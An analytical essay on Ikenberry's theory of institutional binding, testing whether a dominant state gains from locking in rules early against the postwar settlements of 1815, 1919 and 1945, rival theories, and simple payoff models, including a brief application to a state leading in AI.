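# Institutional binding: whether a rising leader gains from locking in rules early

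## The choice facing a newly powerful state

In international relations theory, institutional binding is a way for a very strong state to make its position last. The state joins rules and organizations that make it hard for any member, itself included, to act alone or withdraw. Weaker states accept its leadership in return, and the rules continue to protect some of its interests after its power has faded. It is not obvious why such a state would agree to this, since it can already get its way in most disputes, and rules that limit everyone will sooner or later limit it too, probably in a dispute it cares about.

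The best-known answer comes from the American political scientist G. John Ikenberry (2001), whose *After Victory* studies what the winners of great wars did with their victories. A great war destroys the old rules and leaves one state far stronger than the rest. Ikenberry calls this a "windfall" of power and says a state can do three things with it. It can dominate, using its material strength to win one dispute after another over who gets what. It can abandon the other states, leaving them to settle the postwar disputes while it goes home. Or it can use some of the windfall to build institutions, hoping to turn a temporary advantage into a lasting order that other states will accept.

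A small ally may well fear both domination and abandonment, since a patron strong enough to push it around is also strong enough to do without it. A leader that wants willing cooperation has to calm both fears. It can do so through what Ikenberry calls *strategic restraint*, deliberately limiting how it uses its power in order to win the consent of others. Since 1815, leaders have increasingly done this through institutions. But weaker states that tie themselves to a leader become more exposed to its power, and if they expect it to decline, they might do better to wait and bargain later. Ikenberry therefore has to explain why both sides would agree to such institutions.

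### The terms of the argument

The *leading state*, or leader, is the one with the most power in a given order or technology. *Secondary states* are the weaker states, including middle powers, that must decide whether to accept the leader's order. All of them deal with each other under *anarchy*, which in this literature means that there is no authority above states to enforce their agreements. *Hegemony* exists when one state is so much more powerful than the others that it can organize relations among them.

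Weaker states can ally against a hegemon, and the theorist Kenneth Waltz expected them to, because the stronger side is the one that threatens them. Ikenberry, in *Liberal Leviathan* (2011), replies that such balancing is less regular than Waltz's theory implies, and cites a survey of 7,500 years of international systems which found balanced and unbalanced distributions of power about equally common. He distinguishes orders based on balance, on command (a dominant state imposes the rules) and on consent (states accept common rules that also restrain the strong). Real orders mix these. Consent gives a leader *legitimacy*, meaning that other states accept its right to lead and comply partly for that reason. A leader without legitimacy has to spend more on threats, payments and policing to get the same compliance, so its *enforcement cost* is higher.

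Anarchy also makes promises hard to believe. A *credible commitment* is a promise that others believe because keeping it will still be in the promiser's interest when the time comes, or because breaking it will be impossible. A very strong state has particular difficulty making one, since nobody can do much to punish it for changing its mind. A *binding institution* is meant to make its promises credible. Ikenberry uses the term for intergovernmental bodies, especially security alliances, that create commitment and restraint among the great powers. Daniel Deudney and Ikenberry, in *The nature and sources of liberal international order* (1999), use the word "co-binding" for such security institutions, because they bind the leader as well as the other members. They work by raising the *exit cost*, which is what a state loses by breaking or leaving an agreement. In time they may also produce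 *lock-in*, where a rule persists, even if conditions have changed, because states would lose too much by switching. A leader that instead bargains case by case, with whatever power it has at the time, keeps a *free hand*.

Ikenberry calls an order "constitutional", by analogy with domestic politics, when its institutions restrain power enough. A party that wins an election in a constitutional democracy can govern but cannot jail its opponents or cancel the next vote, so the losers can accept defeat. Constitutional orders, in Ikenberry's phrase, "limit the returns to power" by restricting what a state can do with a momentary advantage. They do this to varying degrees, and an order that rests purely on coercion or on a balance of power does not do it at all. An earlier article by Ikenberry, *Constitutional Politics in International Relations* (1998), described constitutions as "compromises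 or gambits" in which a leading state agrees to limit its power. Gambit seems the better word, since the leader gives up something now for an uncertain return. The historian Alex Roland (2003), reviewing *After Victory*, found that its new vocabulary expressed the old idea that might should not make right.

### What makes binding more likely

Ikenberry expects more binding when the power gap after the war is large and when more of the states in the settlement are democracies.

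Ikenberry argues that a large lead in power gives a state more reason to agree to rules, though one might expect the strongest state to need them least. Such a state has more to trade and can afford to give up gains now for gains later. Its restraint is worth more to weaker states because it could otherwise do them more harm, and the gap in power makes them keener to get commitments from it. He also argues that democracies can enter binding institutions and reassure their partners more convincingly than autocracies can, so the institutions that connect democracies are "stickier" and their commitments more likely to hold.

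He tests this on the postwar settlements of 1815, 1919 and 1945. The settlements of 1648 and 1713 were also major, but they worked mainly by separating and balancing the great powers.

In 1815, after the defeat of Napoleon, Britain held the leading position. The victors took France back into the circle of great powers, recognized its legitimate security interests and set up a process for consulting on later problems, known as the Concert of Europe. Ikenberry reads this as a leader's first attempt to restrain power through institutions. He quotes the political scientist Robert Jervis, who wrote that statesmen came to believe "menacing states could best be contained by keeping close ties on them." But the settlement is a rather weak example of binding. A proposed general security guarantee failed, in Ikenberry's view mainly because the states involved, most of them far from democratic, could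 not make commitments that others would trust. The most visible example was Tsar Alexander of Russia, whose foreign policy was personal and eccentric. In his later book, Ikenberry discusses the Vienna settlement as part of the history of the balance of power, as a case of great powers learning restraint.

By 1919 the United States had become the leading power, and democracy was common among the Western powers. President Woodrow Wilson proposed a League of Nations. European leaders worried about both American domination and American abandonment, and they tried to draw the United States into a security commitment, so Ikenberry concludes that an institutional bargain was within reach. But the effort failed. The Treaty of Versailles imposed heavy reparations, one-sided disarmament and partial occupation on Germany, and the US Senate refused to approve the treaty, which kept the United States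 out of the League. Ikenberry blames Wilson's stubborn convictions about law and institutions, poor use of American power, missed opportunities and conflicting interests among the allies. He calls these reasons more "idiosyncratic" than structural. He may be right, but this verdict is convenient for the theory, because both of its predictors, a strong leader and democratic partners, were present and he attributes the failure to other factors.

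The United States was in a far stronger position in 1945 than it had been in 1919, or than Britain had been in 1815. Between 1944 and 1951 it led the founding of the Bretton Woods institutions (the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank), the United Nations, NATO and a security treaty with Japan. Ikenberry argues that the size of the power gap made European governments eager for commitments, and that American leaders accepted some limits on their own conduct in exchange for consent. He acknowledges that the limits were uneven, since the United States tried to lock the others in while leaving itself as free as possible. The bargain also covered only part of the world. According to Roland's summary of the book, Washington built one order to contain the communist bloc by traditional instruments of power. It built another with Japan and the European democracies, in which rules and dispute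 procedures would handle disagreements.

The Western order is hard to judge because the Soviet threat might have united these states even without institutions. Ikenberry concedes this and relies heavily on the 1990s, when the threat had gone but NATO and the other Western institutions continued. His retrospective essay, *Reflections on After Victory* (2019), discusses harder tests that came after the book, including the Iraq War, the rise of China and the first Trump administration.

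Three settlements are few cases for testing two predictors, the power gap and democracy. Both were most favorable in 1945, so we cannot tell from them how much each contributed to the result. Ikenberry calls his model an ideal type to which none of the settlements fully conforms. He also limits his question to how far leaders went in using institutions from 1815 onward. Explaining why some leaders used them and others did not would, he notes, require a comparison with the earlier settlements.

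### Two rival accounts

Robert Gilpin (1981), in *War and Change in World Politics*, gave the account of order that Ikenberry most needs to answer. Gilpin grants that consensus and mutual interest play some part in international rules, but he thinks the rules rest mainly on "the power and interests of the dominant groups or states". Rome gave the Mediterranean its law, and Western states later imposed what is now called international law. Gilpin bases a great power's right to rule on victory in the last great war, on the public goods it provides, such as security or a working economic order, and on shared religious or ideological values. He thinks the public goods and shared values usually count for little between states. The rules then last about as long as the power behind them. As Ikenberry summarizes the rest of the cycle in *Power, Order, and Change in World Politics*, technology and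 production spread, the old rules no longer fit the new distribution of power, and a rising state eventually overturns them, through war at the great turning points. If Gilpin is right, a leader gains little by writing rules to protect itself after it declines, because the rules will weaken as its power does. Randall Schweller (2001), in *The Problem of International Order Revisited*, likewise doubted that interlocking institutions can effectively limit a hegemon.

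Robert Keohane's theory is much closer to Ikenberry's. In *After Hegemony*, Keohane (1984) asked what would happen to economic cooperation as American dominance shrank. His answer relies on *regimes*, the principles, rules and procedures around which governments' expectations converge in some area such as trade. Regimes have little enforcement power, but they give governments information about each other, make agreements easier to negotiate and make cheating less attractive. Without common rules, a discriminatory trade deal would be an isolated matter, but under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the forerunner of the World Trade Organization, it was a violation that justified retaliation and affected dealings on many other issues. Keohane also argued that regimes are easier to maintain than to create, so they can outlast the dominance of the state that set them up.

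In *The Promise of Institutionalist Theory*, Keohane and Lisa Martin (1995) include making commitments more credible among the things institutions can do, which is close to the idea of binding. Ikenberry disagrees with Keohane partly about timing. He reads Keohane as holding that institutions matter most after the hegemon has declined, and adds that they also matter at the beginning, when strong and weak states have to reach an agreement. He also thinks that relations among the industrial democracies are now so deep that cheating is no longer the main worry.

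For a leader deciding whether to bind itself, the practical disagreement is over what happens to the rules once its power declines. Gilpin would expect them to collapse. Keohane would expect useful rules to survive, whoever wrote them, because the states that remain in them still benefit. Only Ikenberry gives the leader a strong reason to write the rules early and in its own favor.

### The same choice for a leader in AI

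A country that expects to lead in artificial intelligence faces a version of this choice. It could propose rules while other states still have something to bargain with, or avoid commitments and see how large its lead becomes. That lead might become a *decisive capability gap*, meaning one so large that the leader could impose its preferred outcomes and other states could not stop it or catch up. It is unclear what would then hold the leader to agreements it had signed. Ikenberry's argument needs some adjustment to fit this case. He wrote about states that had just won a war, when the old order had been destroyed and the new distribution of power was fairly clear. An AI leader would still be rising, with its rivals undefeated and existing institutions still in place, and no one, including the leader, would know how large the windfall would be or whether there would be one.

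## The exchange of restraint for consent

In Ikenberry's account, a leader that binds itself gives up some of its own freedom of action in return for other states giving up some of theirs. It would prefer rules that bind every other state and leave it free to do as it pleases, but every other state wants the same for itself, so no state gets it. How much the leader has to give up depends on how much each side wants what the other has. Between 1944 and 1951, the United States gave up very different amounts of freedom in return for different things.

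### What each side puts in

The leader mainly offers to stop using its power arbitrarily. It will still win most disputes, but through procedures that other governments know in advance and can plan around. It also gives those governments a say in its decisions and dependable access to what they need from it, such as its market or military protection. In return, they accept its leadership, take part in the institutions it sponsors and do not form an alliance against it. Much of this consists of things they do not do, so a leader can easily undervalue it.

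Ikenberry gives two reasons why weaker states may agree to rules early instead of waiting for the leader to decline. First, the leader would be unrestrained while they waited. Second, they may need gains sooner than the leader does. A leader that accepts rules takes less at the start, and a government short of food and foreign currency cares far more about this year than about its bargaining position in twenty years. Because the two sides discount the future at different rates, the same deal can appeal to both.

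The value of a state's restraint depends on the harm it could otherwise do. Ikenberry notes that few governments would offer much for a promise by Chad to bind itself. The leader also has to care what the weaker states do and expect them to keep their side of the bargain. If these conditions hold and others believe the leader's promises, its ability to bind itself becomes a form of power, because it can trade that ability for something else. This logic is uncomfortably close to that of a protection racket, since the leader gains something in return for not doing harm, and could gain more if it were more dangerous. The difference has to lie in what the weaker states receive beyond relief from threats.

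### What the United States gave up and what it kept

In July 1944, delegates from forty-four countries met at Bretton Woods, New Hampshire, and agreed to set up the International Monetary Fund, which would lend to governments short of foreign currency and oversee exchange rates, and the World Bank, which would finance reconstruction. The United States had at first wanted open trade, and in particular an end to the preferences that Britain and its empire had given each other's goods since 1932. British ministers feared that open trade would cost jobs. John Maynard Keynes, negotiating for Britain, and Harry Dexter White of the US Treasury avoided this dispute by focusing on money instead of trade. According to Ikenberry, they agreed that currencies should be convertible, meaning that holders could exchange one for another, but that governments should also have the means to protect employment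 when they ran short of foreign exchange.

The United States gave up its purer version of free trade, put up the largest share of the money and accepted rules on the value of the dollar, including a promise, which it dropped in 1971, to exchange dollars for gold. It kept control over how much money the institutions would have. Keynes had wanted creditor countries, which in practice meant the United States, to do more for debtors than the final agreement required. Voting power also depended on financial contributions, called quotas. Each member of the Fund had 250 votes plus one for every $100,000 of its quota, and the United States held more than a quarter of the total. Changing the quotas took four-fifths of the votes. Raising the Bank's capital of $10 billion took three-fourths, under the articles in the *Bretton Woods Agreement Act*. Washington alone could therefore block either change.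 It did not have enough votes to dictate everyday decisions, though in 1946 it had most of the money that anyone wanted to borrow.

Washington also bargained with Britain outside the institutions. Keynes returned in the autumn of 1945 to ask for help because Britain was running out of gold and dollars, and he secured a credit of $3.75 billion. In exchange, Britain had to lift its currency controls and reduce its restrictions on trade. The Fund's articles let members keep currency controls through a postwar transition, but the loan agreement required Britain to lift them within a year of taking effect. When sterling became convertible in July 1947, holders rushed to turn pounds into dollars, and within weeks the government brought the controls back. The United States had lent money on easy terms but given up hardly any freedom of action. It used that freedom to take back part of what it had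 conceded at Bretton Woods, and the run on the pound that followed was an argument for the Fund's slower timetable.

Governments also planned an International Trade Organization and signed its charter in Havana in 1948. Each member would have had one vote. Congress never approved the charter, and by the end of 1950 the Truman administration had stopped seeking approval. That left the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, which the United States had joined by executive action and could leave on sixty days' notice. The United States still accepted a constraint there, since it had to extend its tariff cuts to all members. Judith Goldstein and Joanne Gowa, whom Ikenberry cites, argue that smaller states needed this American commitment before they would risk opening their markets. The failure of the Havana charter also fits the theory, though in an unflattering way, because the United States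 stayed out of the economic organization in which it would have had the least formal control. American business groups had other complaints about the charter, notably the exceptions it allowed.

By 1947 the Bretton Woods institutions were too small to repair the damage in Europe. The Marshall Plan sent about $14 billion, which Ikenberry puts at roughly 5 percent of American national product in 1948. For most recipients the aid came to between 3 and 6 percent of national income in the first years. Washington insisted that the Europeans form a joint organization to divide the funds, rather than bargaining with each country separately. In that organization, officials questioned each other about their national economic policies. Washington also pressed for a European customs union, even though it would discriminate against American exports. The United States gave up money and commercial advantage,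 but these concessions did little to bind it, since Congress could stop voting the money. The plan is therefore better evidence that a leader will spend money and give up trade advantages for cooperation than that it will restrict its own future choices.

The United States accepted a lasting obligation in NATO, rather reluctantly. Some American officials, including the diplomat George Kennan, had hoped that a united Europe would become an independent center of power and take over part of the burden. The British and French governments wanted the Americans to stay, and traded steps toward European integration for American commitments. In the treaty of April 1949, the United States promised to treat an attack on any member as an attack on all. It kept the right to decide how to respond, because Article 5 obliges each member only to take "such action as it deems necessary". It also held the supreme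 command of the alliance's forces and kept its atomic weapons under its own control, after its 1946 proposal for international control had failed. In practice, joint military planning and, from 1951, the additional American divisions in Europe made it hard for Washington to stand aside.

In return for their consent, the Europeans seem to have wanted American commitment more than American restraint. The historian J.M. Roberts (2001), in *Pushing Restraint*, a review of *After Victory*, points out that demands for demobilization limited what the United States could do after 1945. A French minister in 1948 had more reason to worry that the Americans would go home than that they would be domineering. Ikenberry's theory covers both fears, but they call for different remedies. A promise to stay does not by itself limit what the leader does while it is there.

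In East Asia the United States made separate treaties with Japan, Korea and others, and accepted fewer limits on itself than in Europe. Ikenberry argues that Washington wanted less from Asia, mainly military bases, so it had less reason to offer restraint in return. Another explanation, from Victor Cha, is that separate treaties helped Washington restrain allies who might have dragged it into a war. Western Europe also had several democracies of similar size to bind together, whereas Japan had no obvious partners. Ikenberry adds that American dominance was more complete in Asia, so Washington needed institutions less. This is hard to reconcile with his general prediction that a larger power gap leads to more binding. A larger gap apparently makes the leader's restraint more valuable to others but reduces the leader's need to offer it, and the theory does not establish which effect is stronger.

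### Legitimacy as a saving

Suppose a leader could take 100 a year by pressing every advantage, but would have to spend 50 on threats, payments and policing. Under agreed rules it takes only 80 but spends 20. That leaves it with 60 instead of 50, so it would be better off even if its power never declined. The leader benefits in this way whenever it saves more on enforcement than it gives up in gains.

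In Ikenberry's account, part of the saving comes from the agreement itself, since the leader no longer has to bargain with or threaten each state over each issue. Legitimacy can add to the saving, but a government that complies out of conviction looks much like one that complies out of fear or for money. Good evidence of legitimacy would be an ally complying against its own interests when the leader is neither paying nor threatening it. Another would be the same leader, with roughly the same power, paying more for cooperation when it acts without others' approval. The wars against Iraq in 1991 and 2003 come close to such a test.

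The Soviet Union sent tanks into Hungary in 1956 and Czechoslovakia in 1968 to keep control of its allies. By contrast, when France left NATO's military command in 1966 and told American forces to leave the country, the United States withdrew them. France remained in the alliance, which made its decision easier for Washington to tolerate. Still, the contrast is awkward for Chalmers Johnson, a critic of American foreign policy who, as Ikenberry reports, considered the American "empire" as coercive as the Soviet one.

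West German support for the dollar, from the 1950s to the early 1970s, is weaker evidence. West Germany acted partly out of a sense of obligation to the alliance, but it also depended on American troops, so the support may have been payment for protection. If Marshall aid bought cooperation, it was also a cost of gaining consent. In that case, consent was expensive in the late 1940s and any saving came later.

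### Whether the Soviet threat explains allied consent

The order of events counts against the view that fear of the Soviet Union, without American restraint, fully explains allied consent. In February 1942, when the Soviet Union was an ally, Britain promised to work toward ending trade discrimination in return for wartime aid. Soviet delegates attended Bretton Woods. The IMF's *Articles of Agreement of the International Monetary Fund* (1945) took effect on December 27, 1945, some weeks before Stalin's speech on the struggle between the capitalist and socialist worlds and Churchill's on the "iron curtain". President Truman did not offer help to countries resisting communism until March 1947, and NATO followed two years later. These dates support Deudney and Ikenberry's conclusion that the order's origins predate the full Cold War.

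But the early institutions did rather little at first. Sterling convertibility collapsed, and the main European currencies did not become convertible until late 1958. The aid and protection that mattered most to Western Europe came after 1947, and American officials obtained much of the money by pointing to the Soviet Union. Congress had shown little enthusiasm for the British loan when the Treasury secretary, Fred Vinson, warned that without it the world would split into rival economic blocs. In early 1946 the administration added a national security argument, and the loan passed. The United States designed the economic institutions for reasons that had little to do with the Soviet Union, but it would probably not have paid for the rest of the settlement without the Soviet threat.

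This evidence, however, bears mostly on American willingness to pay and less on why the allies agreed. Germany worried them too. The French government would accept German recovery only if the United States joined in guaranteeing France's security. When a senator asked Dean Acheson, the secretary of state, whether NATO gave Europeans some confidence against a resurgent Germany as well as Russia, Acheson answered that it "works in all directions". Roberts, by contrast, stresses the Red Army's physical supremacy in Eastern Europe, which American power could not counter. Governments within reach of that army may not have cared much about the exact terms of American leadership.

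The United States conceded more from 1947 to 1949 than it had from 1944 to 1946. The bargaining theory suggests the opposite, because a common enemy makes allies more desperate for a protector, so the leader should need to concede less to get their consent. The most likely reason is that the Soviet threat also made Washington want much more from Europe, including its recovery, its unity and the inclusion of West Germany. If so, the threat made the United States willing to offer more in return, and restraint and commitment remained part of that offer.

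### Joining because the alternative has gone

Lloyd Gruber's *Ruling the World* (2000) raises a different doubt, that a state may consent to an arrangement that harms it. According to a synopsis at the bookseller Powell's, some members "may incur substantial losses relative to the original, non-cooperative status quo". They stay because the states that benefit have what Gruber calls "go-it-alone power": many of them would continue to gain even if the losers left. For example, a weaker state might get 10 under existing arrangements, which disappear when stronger states found a new regime among themselves. It now gets 7 if it joins and 4 if it stays out, so it joins voluntarily and ends up 3 worse off than before. An observer who compared only the 7 and the 4 would wrongly conclude that the state had benefited.

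Gruber's cases are European monetary union and the North American Free Trade Agreement, but the British loan fits the argument well. American wartime aid had kept Britain supplied until August 1945, when Truman ended it within days of Japan's surrender. British ministers then had to choose between the American terms and severe austerity. Many in Parliament would rather have had the prewar system of imperial preference, with enough dollars to run it, but that was no longer available.

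Most of the settlement fits the idea of go-it-alone power less well. The war, not the United States, had destroyed the old order, and Marshall aid left its recipients better off by almost any standard. Go-it-alone power also requires a leader that can do without the others. An open world economy that excluded Britain and the countries using sterling would have been worth much less to the United States, which is one reason Keynes could bargain at all. In NATO's case, the Europeans did much of the asking. Some states also stayed out of the International Monetary Fund. The Soviet Union never joined. New Zealand's delegation reported on the conference in *United Nations Monetary and Financial Conference* (1944), with appendices on quotas and voting power, and New Zealand, which had an alternative in the sterling area, stayed out until 1961.

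Gruber and Ikenberry are partly measuring from different starting points. Ikenberry compares how weaker states do with how they would do under an unrestrained leader, while Gruber compares it with how they did before the leader changed their options. Britain in 1946 may have been better off by Ikenberry's measure and worse off by Gruber's. Ikenberry cites Gruber's book on how powerful states use institutions to turn a temporary advantage into lasting benefits. Rosecrance, in *Has Realism Become Cost-Benefit Analysis?*, credited Gruber with new insight into why states join institutions when doing so goes against balance-of-power reasoning, but rejected his explanation of why institutions had multiplied. Even if Gruber is right about only some members, the leader saves little on those members, because a state that joined for lack of an alternative has good reason to leave once it is offered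 one, and until then the leader will have to keep paying or threatening it to stay.

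## When binding early pays: decline, growth and uncertainty

Rules can reduce the enforcement a leader needs whether or not its power is fading. Ikenberry makes the more distinctive claim that a leader should also bind itself because its power will fade. Henry Nau quotes this premise in *Institutionalized Disagreement* (2002), in which he, Jervis and Schweller argued by letter over *After Victory*. According to the premise, the leading state comes out of a great war "sitting on a declining power base", and rules can "extend the stream of benefits and advantages into the future".

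Much of the argument for locking in rules early depends on the leader expecting to decline. A leader that expected to be stronger in twenty years would, by binding itself, give up gains now and larger ones later. The decline also has to come soon enough for the government to care about it. Every dominant state so far has eventually declined, so the prospect of decline alone cannot explain why some leaders bound themselves more than others.

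### A two-period illustration

A small calculation shows how much depends on the expected change in power. It is only an illustration, and the numbers are invented.

Suppose the leader and the other states divide gains worth 1 in each of two periods, now and later. With a free hand the leader takes a share *p1* now and *p2* later, and pays an enforcement cost *c* each time. If it binds itself, it receives *b* in both periods and, for simplicity, pays nothing for enforcement. The discount factor *d*, between 0 and 1, is the weight it gives to later gains. Binding is better for the leader if

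b(1 + d) > p1 + d·p2 − c(1 + d).

Let *p1* be 0.7, *b* 0.6, *d* 0.9 and *c* 0.05. Binding then gives the leader 0.6 × 1.9 = 1.14, whatever happens to its power, while the value of not binding depends on *p2*.

| Leader's later share (*p2*) | Free hand | Bound | Better choice | Enforcement cost at which the two are equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (decline) | 1.055 | 1.14 | Bind | 0.005 |
| 0.7 (no change) | 1.235 | 1.14 | Free hand | 0.10 |
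| 0.9 (growth) | 1.415 | 1.14 | Free hand | 0.195 |

The declining leader gives up 0.05 now, receiving 0.6 instead of 0.65 after enforcement, and gains 0.15 later. This is worthwhile unless the leader weights the later period less than a third as much as the present. A leader whose power stays the same loses 0.05 in both periods, and a growing leader loses 0.05 now and 0.25 later. The turning point is a later share of about 0.59, so a fairly modest decline is enough to make early binding worthwhile.

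Legitimacy can justify binding even when a leader is not declining, if enforcement costs are high enough. A leader with constant power would bind itself if coercion cost it more than 0.10 per period, which is a seventh of what it takes. A leader that expects to grow would need a much higher cost, almost 0.2 per period.

The calculation also assumes that the rules are worth as much to the leader later as they are now, which Gilpin would deny. If the rules followed power, the declining leader would receive 0.6 now and 0.5 later, for a total of 1.05. That is slightly less than the 1.055 it could get with a free hand, so it would have no reason to bind itself early.

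In the letters by Jervis and colleagues, Jervis argues that institutions can also grow stronger with time. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade lowered tariffs, and the resulting growth in trade increased domestic support for open markets, which prepared the way for the stronger World Trade Organization. Schweller answers with Gilpin's view and reasonably proposes testing the two by whether states depart from the rules more or less often as the leader declines. The test works only if the leader is clearly in decline, and the United States was not when they wrote in 2002.

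### Not knowing who will lead

A state may not know whether it will grow or decline. Suppose its later share will be 0.9 if it wins a contest for the lead, which it does with probability *q*, and 0.1 if a rival wins. A risk-neutral state, which cares only about the average outcome, will bind itself if *q* is below about 0.62, so it will accept rules even when it is somewhat more likely to win than lose. In the later period, the rules leave it 0.25 worse off if it wins but 0.55 better off if it loses. A state that disliked risk would accept them at even higher odds of winning.

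This holds only if the rules would also restrain a victorious rival. If the rival would certainly discard them, the state binds itself without gaining any protection. If there is an even chance that the rival would respect them, the threshold falls from 0.62 to about 0.42. The calculation also assumes that the state itself could not abandon the rules after winning, which is doubtful if its lead is very large.

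The rival also has to agree. Suppose it receives whatever the first state does not, which is 0.3 now without rules and 0.4 in both periods with them, and has the same enforcement cost and discount factor. It will want the rules only if *q* is above about 0.35, so both states want them when *q* is between 0.35 and 0.62. A state that is confident of winning will refuse these terms, so the two have to agree on such rules before the contest is decided.

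Politicians who write constitutions face a similar problem. Ginsburg (2002), in *Economic Analysis and the Design of Constitutional Courts*, asks why they would create courts that can strike down their own laws. They choose the institutions before an election that they may lose, and a strong court will obstruct them if they win but protect them if they lose. In Ginsburg's account, they will want such a court if the probability of losing, multiplied by the harm they expect from losing, exceeds the trouble that independent judges would cause them in office. He calls this the insurance model, although even a risk-neutral party may find the court worthwhile.

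Using data from Eastern Europe, Ginsburg tested the insurance model on eighteen countries by comparing the design of each constitutional court with the strength of the largest party in the legislature. Countries with divided or deadlocked politics tended to have powerful and independent courts. The insurance model predicts this because a dominant party expects to govern and wants few constraints. A rival theory treats a court as a commitment that reassures the other parties. It predicts stronger courts where one party is dominant, because the other parties have more to fear there.

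Ikenberry's argument about the power gap resembles the theory that did worse in this test. He too expects more restraint where one side is much stronger, because the others need more reassurance. The two accounts are compatible if a dominant party expects to remain dominant while a state that has just won a great war expects its lead to shrink. But then the leader's expectations explain the binding better than the size of its lead does. Eighteen countries are a small sample, and courts work inside states that have police and tax collectors.

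Fear of losing power can also make leaders less willing to accept limits. *Judges and Politicians*, a chapter on theories of judicial independence, proposes that political competition reduces independence in regimes that are neither settled democracies nor settled autocracies, because weak incumbents there need obedient courts more than strong ones do. In the calculation above, a government fighting for survival gives the later period very little weight. A leader in rapid decline might likewise take what it can now, so Ikenberry's argument works only if the leader is worried about the future but not desperate.

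### Human rights as insurance

The insurance motive can also lead governments to accept international rules. In *The Origins of Human Rights Regimes* (2000), Moravcsik studied the 1949–50 negotiations over the European Convention on Human Rights to see which governments would accept a binding system in which individuals could bring cases and every member had to accept an international court's jurisdiction.

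All six new or recently restored democracies supported binding enforcement: Austria, France, Iceland, Ireland, Italy and West Germany, although West Germany took part without a vote. Of the seven established democracies, only Belgium supported it, after some hesitation. Britain, the Netherlands, Luxembourg and the Scandinavian monarchies abstained or wanted at least one of the two elements to be optional. Greece and Turkey, where democracy was not yet secure, also opposed it.

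Moravcsik attributes this to what each government feared from its successors. Britain would have had to change some of its laws and would have gained little, because few people expected a dictatorship there. In France and Italy, large Communist parties and the recent memory of fascism made a hostile future government easy to imagine. Pierre-Henri Teitgen, the main French advocate of the convention, said it should guard against fascism, Hitlerism and communism. In Italy the Christian Democrats also put a constitutional court in the postwar constitution, because they feared a majority of Socialists and Communists.

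The pattern is strong for such a small group, and Moravcsik reports that recoding the borderline cases would not remove it. It shows that governments will accept outside limits on their freedom when they fear what might come after them. However, these governments were protecting themselves against opponents at home, who would inherit the treaty obligations if they took power. A leading state can bind a foreign rival it fears only if the rival also signs. Britain also fits poorly with the expectation that leaders bind themselves, since it was the most powerful state in the negotiations and preferred commitments that would mainly apply to others.

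### Why weaker states might not wait

If everyone expects the leader to decline, the weaker states have a reason to refuse its rules and wait for a better deal. Ikenberry answers that waiting would leave them facing an unrestrained leader, perhaps while they urgently need help. The two-period calculation suggests that they can instead ask for the better deal now.

Suppose the weaker states receive whatever the leader does not take and discount the future at the same rate. If the leader's share will fall from 0.7 to 0.5, waiting gives them 0.3 now and 0.5 later, worth 0.75 in total. Rules that give the leader 0.6 are worth 0.76 to them, so they barely accept. If the leader's share will instead fall to 0.4, waiting is worth 0.84 and they refuse those rules. But they would still accept rules that gave the leader up to about 0.56, and the leader would accept anything above about 0.51. A faster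 expected decline therefore reduces the share the leader can obtain but does not prevent an agreement.

The range between those two figures is 0.05 wide, exactly the enforcement cost. When both sides expect the same future and discount it equally, whatever the leader gains by carrying its advantages forward is a loss to the others. The room for agreement therefore comes from the enforcement cost the leader avoids by no longer having to coerce the others, not from decline itself. Impatience among the weaker states adds to that room. If they gave the later period half the weight of the present, they would let the leader have 0.6 even when they expected its share to fall to 0.4. European governments in 1947, short of food and dollars, were presumably closer to this case.

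The same reasoning gives a different result for a leader that expects to grow. If it expects a later share of 0.9, it would reject rules that gave it 0.6 but accept any that gave it more than about 0.745. The weaker states would concede up to about 0.795 to avoid facing its later power. Early binding is therefore still possible, but a rising leader, such as a prospective leader in AI, would demand more than it can take today, and the weaker states would have to believe its forecast.

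Disagreement about the future can prevent a deal. If the leader expects to keep its share of 0.7 while the others expect that share to fall to 0.5, the leader will demand at least 0.65 and the others will offer at most about 0.6. Both sides then prefer to wait.

Kennan described a rival waiting in this way in February 1948, when he headed the US State Department's Policy Planning Staff. He wrote in *Review of Current Trends* (PPS/23) that the Soviet Union would not settle with the United States over Germany while it hoped for a stronger bargaining position soon. Its hopes rested on communist gains in Germany, France, Italy and Greece. If American aid arrived in time and Western Europe recovered its confidence, he expected Soviet leaders to negotiate seriously for the first time since the German surrender. On this view, a leader can sometimes end the waiting by changing what others expect,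 though this may be expensive.

### What American officials expected

Critics of American foreign policy often quote Kennan's PPS/23 as evidence that American planners preferred power to self-restraint. Kennan noted that the United States had about half of the world's wealth but only 6.3 percent of its population. He wrote that the task was to find a pattern of relationships that would let the country keep this advantage without endangering its security. He wanted Americans to stop talking about human rights and democratization because they would soon have to deal in "straight power concepts".

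These passages come from the part of the paper on the Far East. Kennan thought the United States was overextended there and had little to teach Asian peoples. He recommended that it get out of its commitments in China to recover freedom of action, and that it keep Japan and the Philippines in reliable hands. So he did recommend a free hand in Asia, but he also wanted the United States to attempt less there.

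Kennan's advice on Europe was quite different. He supported a European union and closer ties with Britain and Canada, and he thought a stable order could come only from nations capable of "wise restraint". In dealing with Germany, he wrote, the United States would often do better to temper its policies and win the support of Germany's neighbors than to act alone against their wishes. That is close to Ikenberry's strategic restraint. But Kennan distrusted rules meant for all countries, since they might keep the United States from defending itself, and he had little faith in multilateral alliances as protection against Germany. Washington signed the North Atlantic Treaty fourteen months later, so his views are a poor guide to how far it would go in binding itself.

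The paper gives only mixed support to the premise that expected decline favors binding. Kennan wrote that American controls in the Far East were "temporary ones which cannot long endure" and complained that nobody had worked out a permanent structure to replace them. This is almost exactly Ikenberry's reasoning, but it concerns the region where the United States later bound itself less. On the United Nations, Kennan drew the opposite lesson from the prospect of lost influence. The United States could usually find a majority there in 1948, and he called the use of that majority "a dangerous weapon which may some day turn against us". A leader that expects to lose votes has good reason to avoid a body that decides by votes. Expected decline favors binding only if the rules will still protect the leader when it is weaker, as weighted voting at Bretton Woods did and one vote per country would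 not.

American officials must have expected some relative decline, since they were spending billions of dollars to help other economies recover. Kennan wanted to cure what he called Europe's abnormal dependence on American aid. But expecting this decline is different from designing institutions to guard against its effects. In the Policy Planning Staff paper, Kennan based the case for European union mostly on concerns about the Soviet Union, Germany and the cost of aid. He did not present it as a way to preserve American influence after American power had faded.

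Trachtenberg (2025), a historian of the Cold War, concludes in *The Rules-Based International Order* that the US government did not set out to construct a liberal order during or just after the Second World War. Many writers say instead that American leaders looked back on the 1930s and deliberately built a new international system. Trachtenberg also finds that the institutions mattered less than their admirers suppose, and that peace rested on an eventual understanding with the Soviet Union, in which each side respected the other's power and interests.

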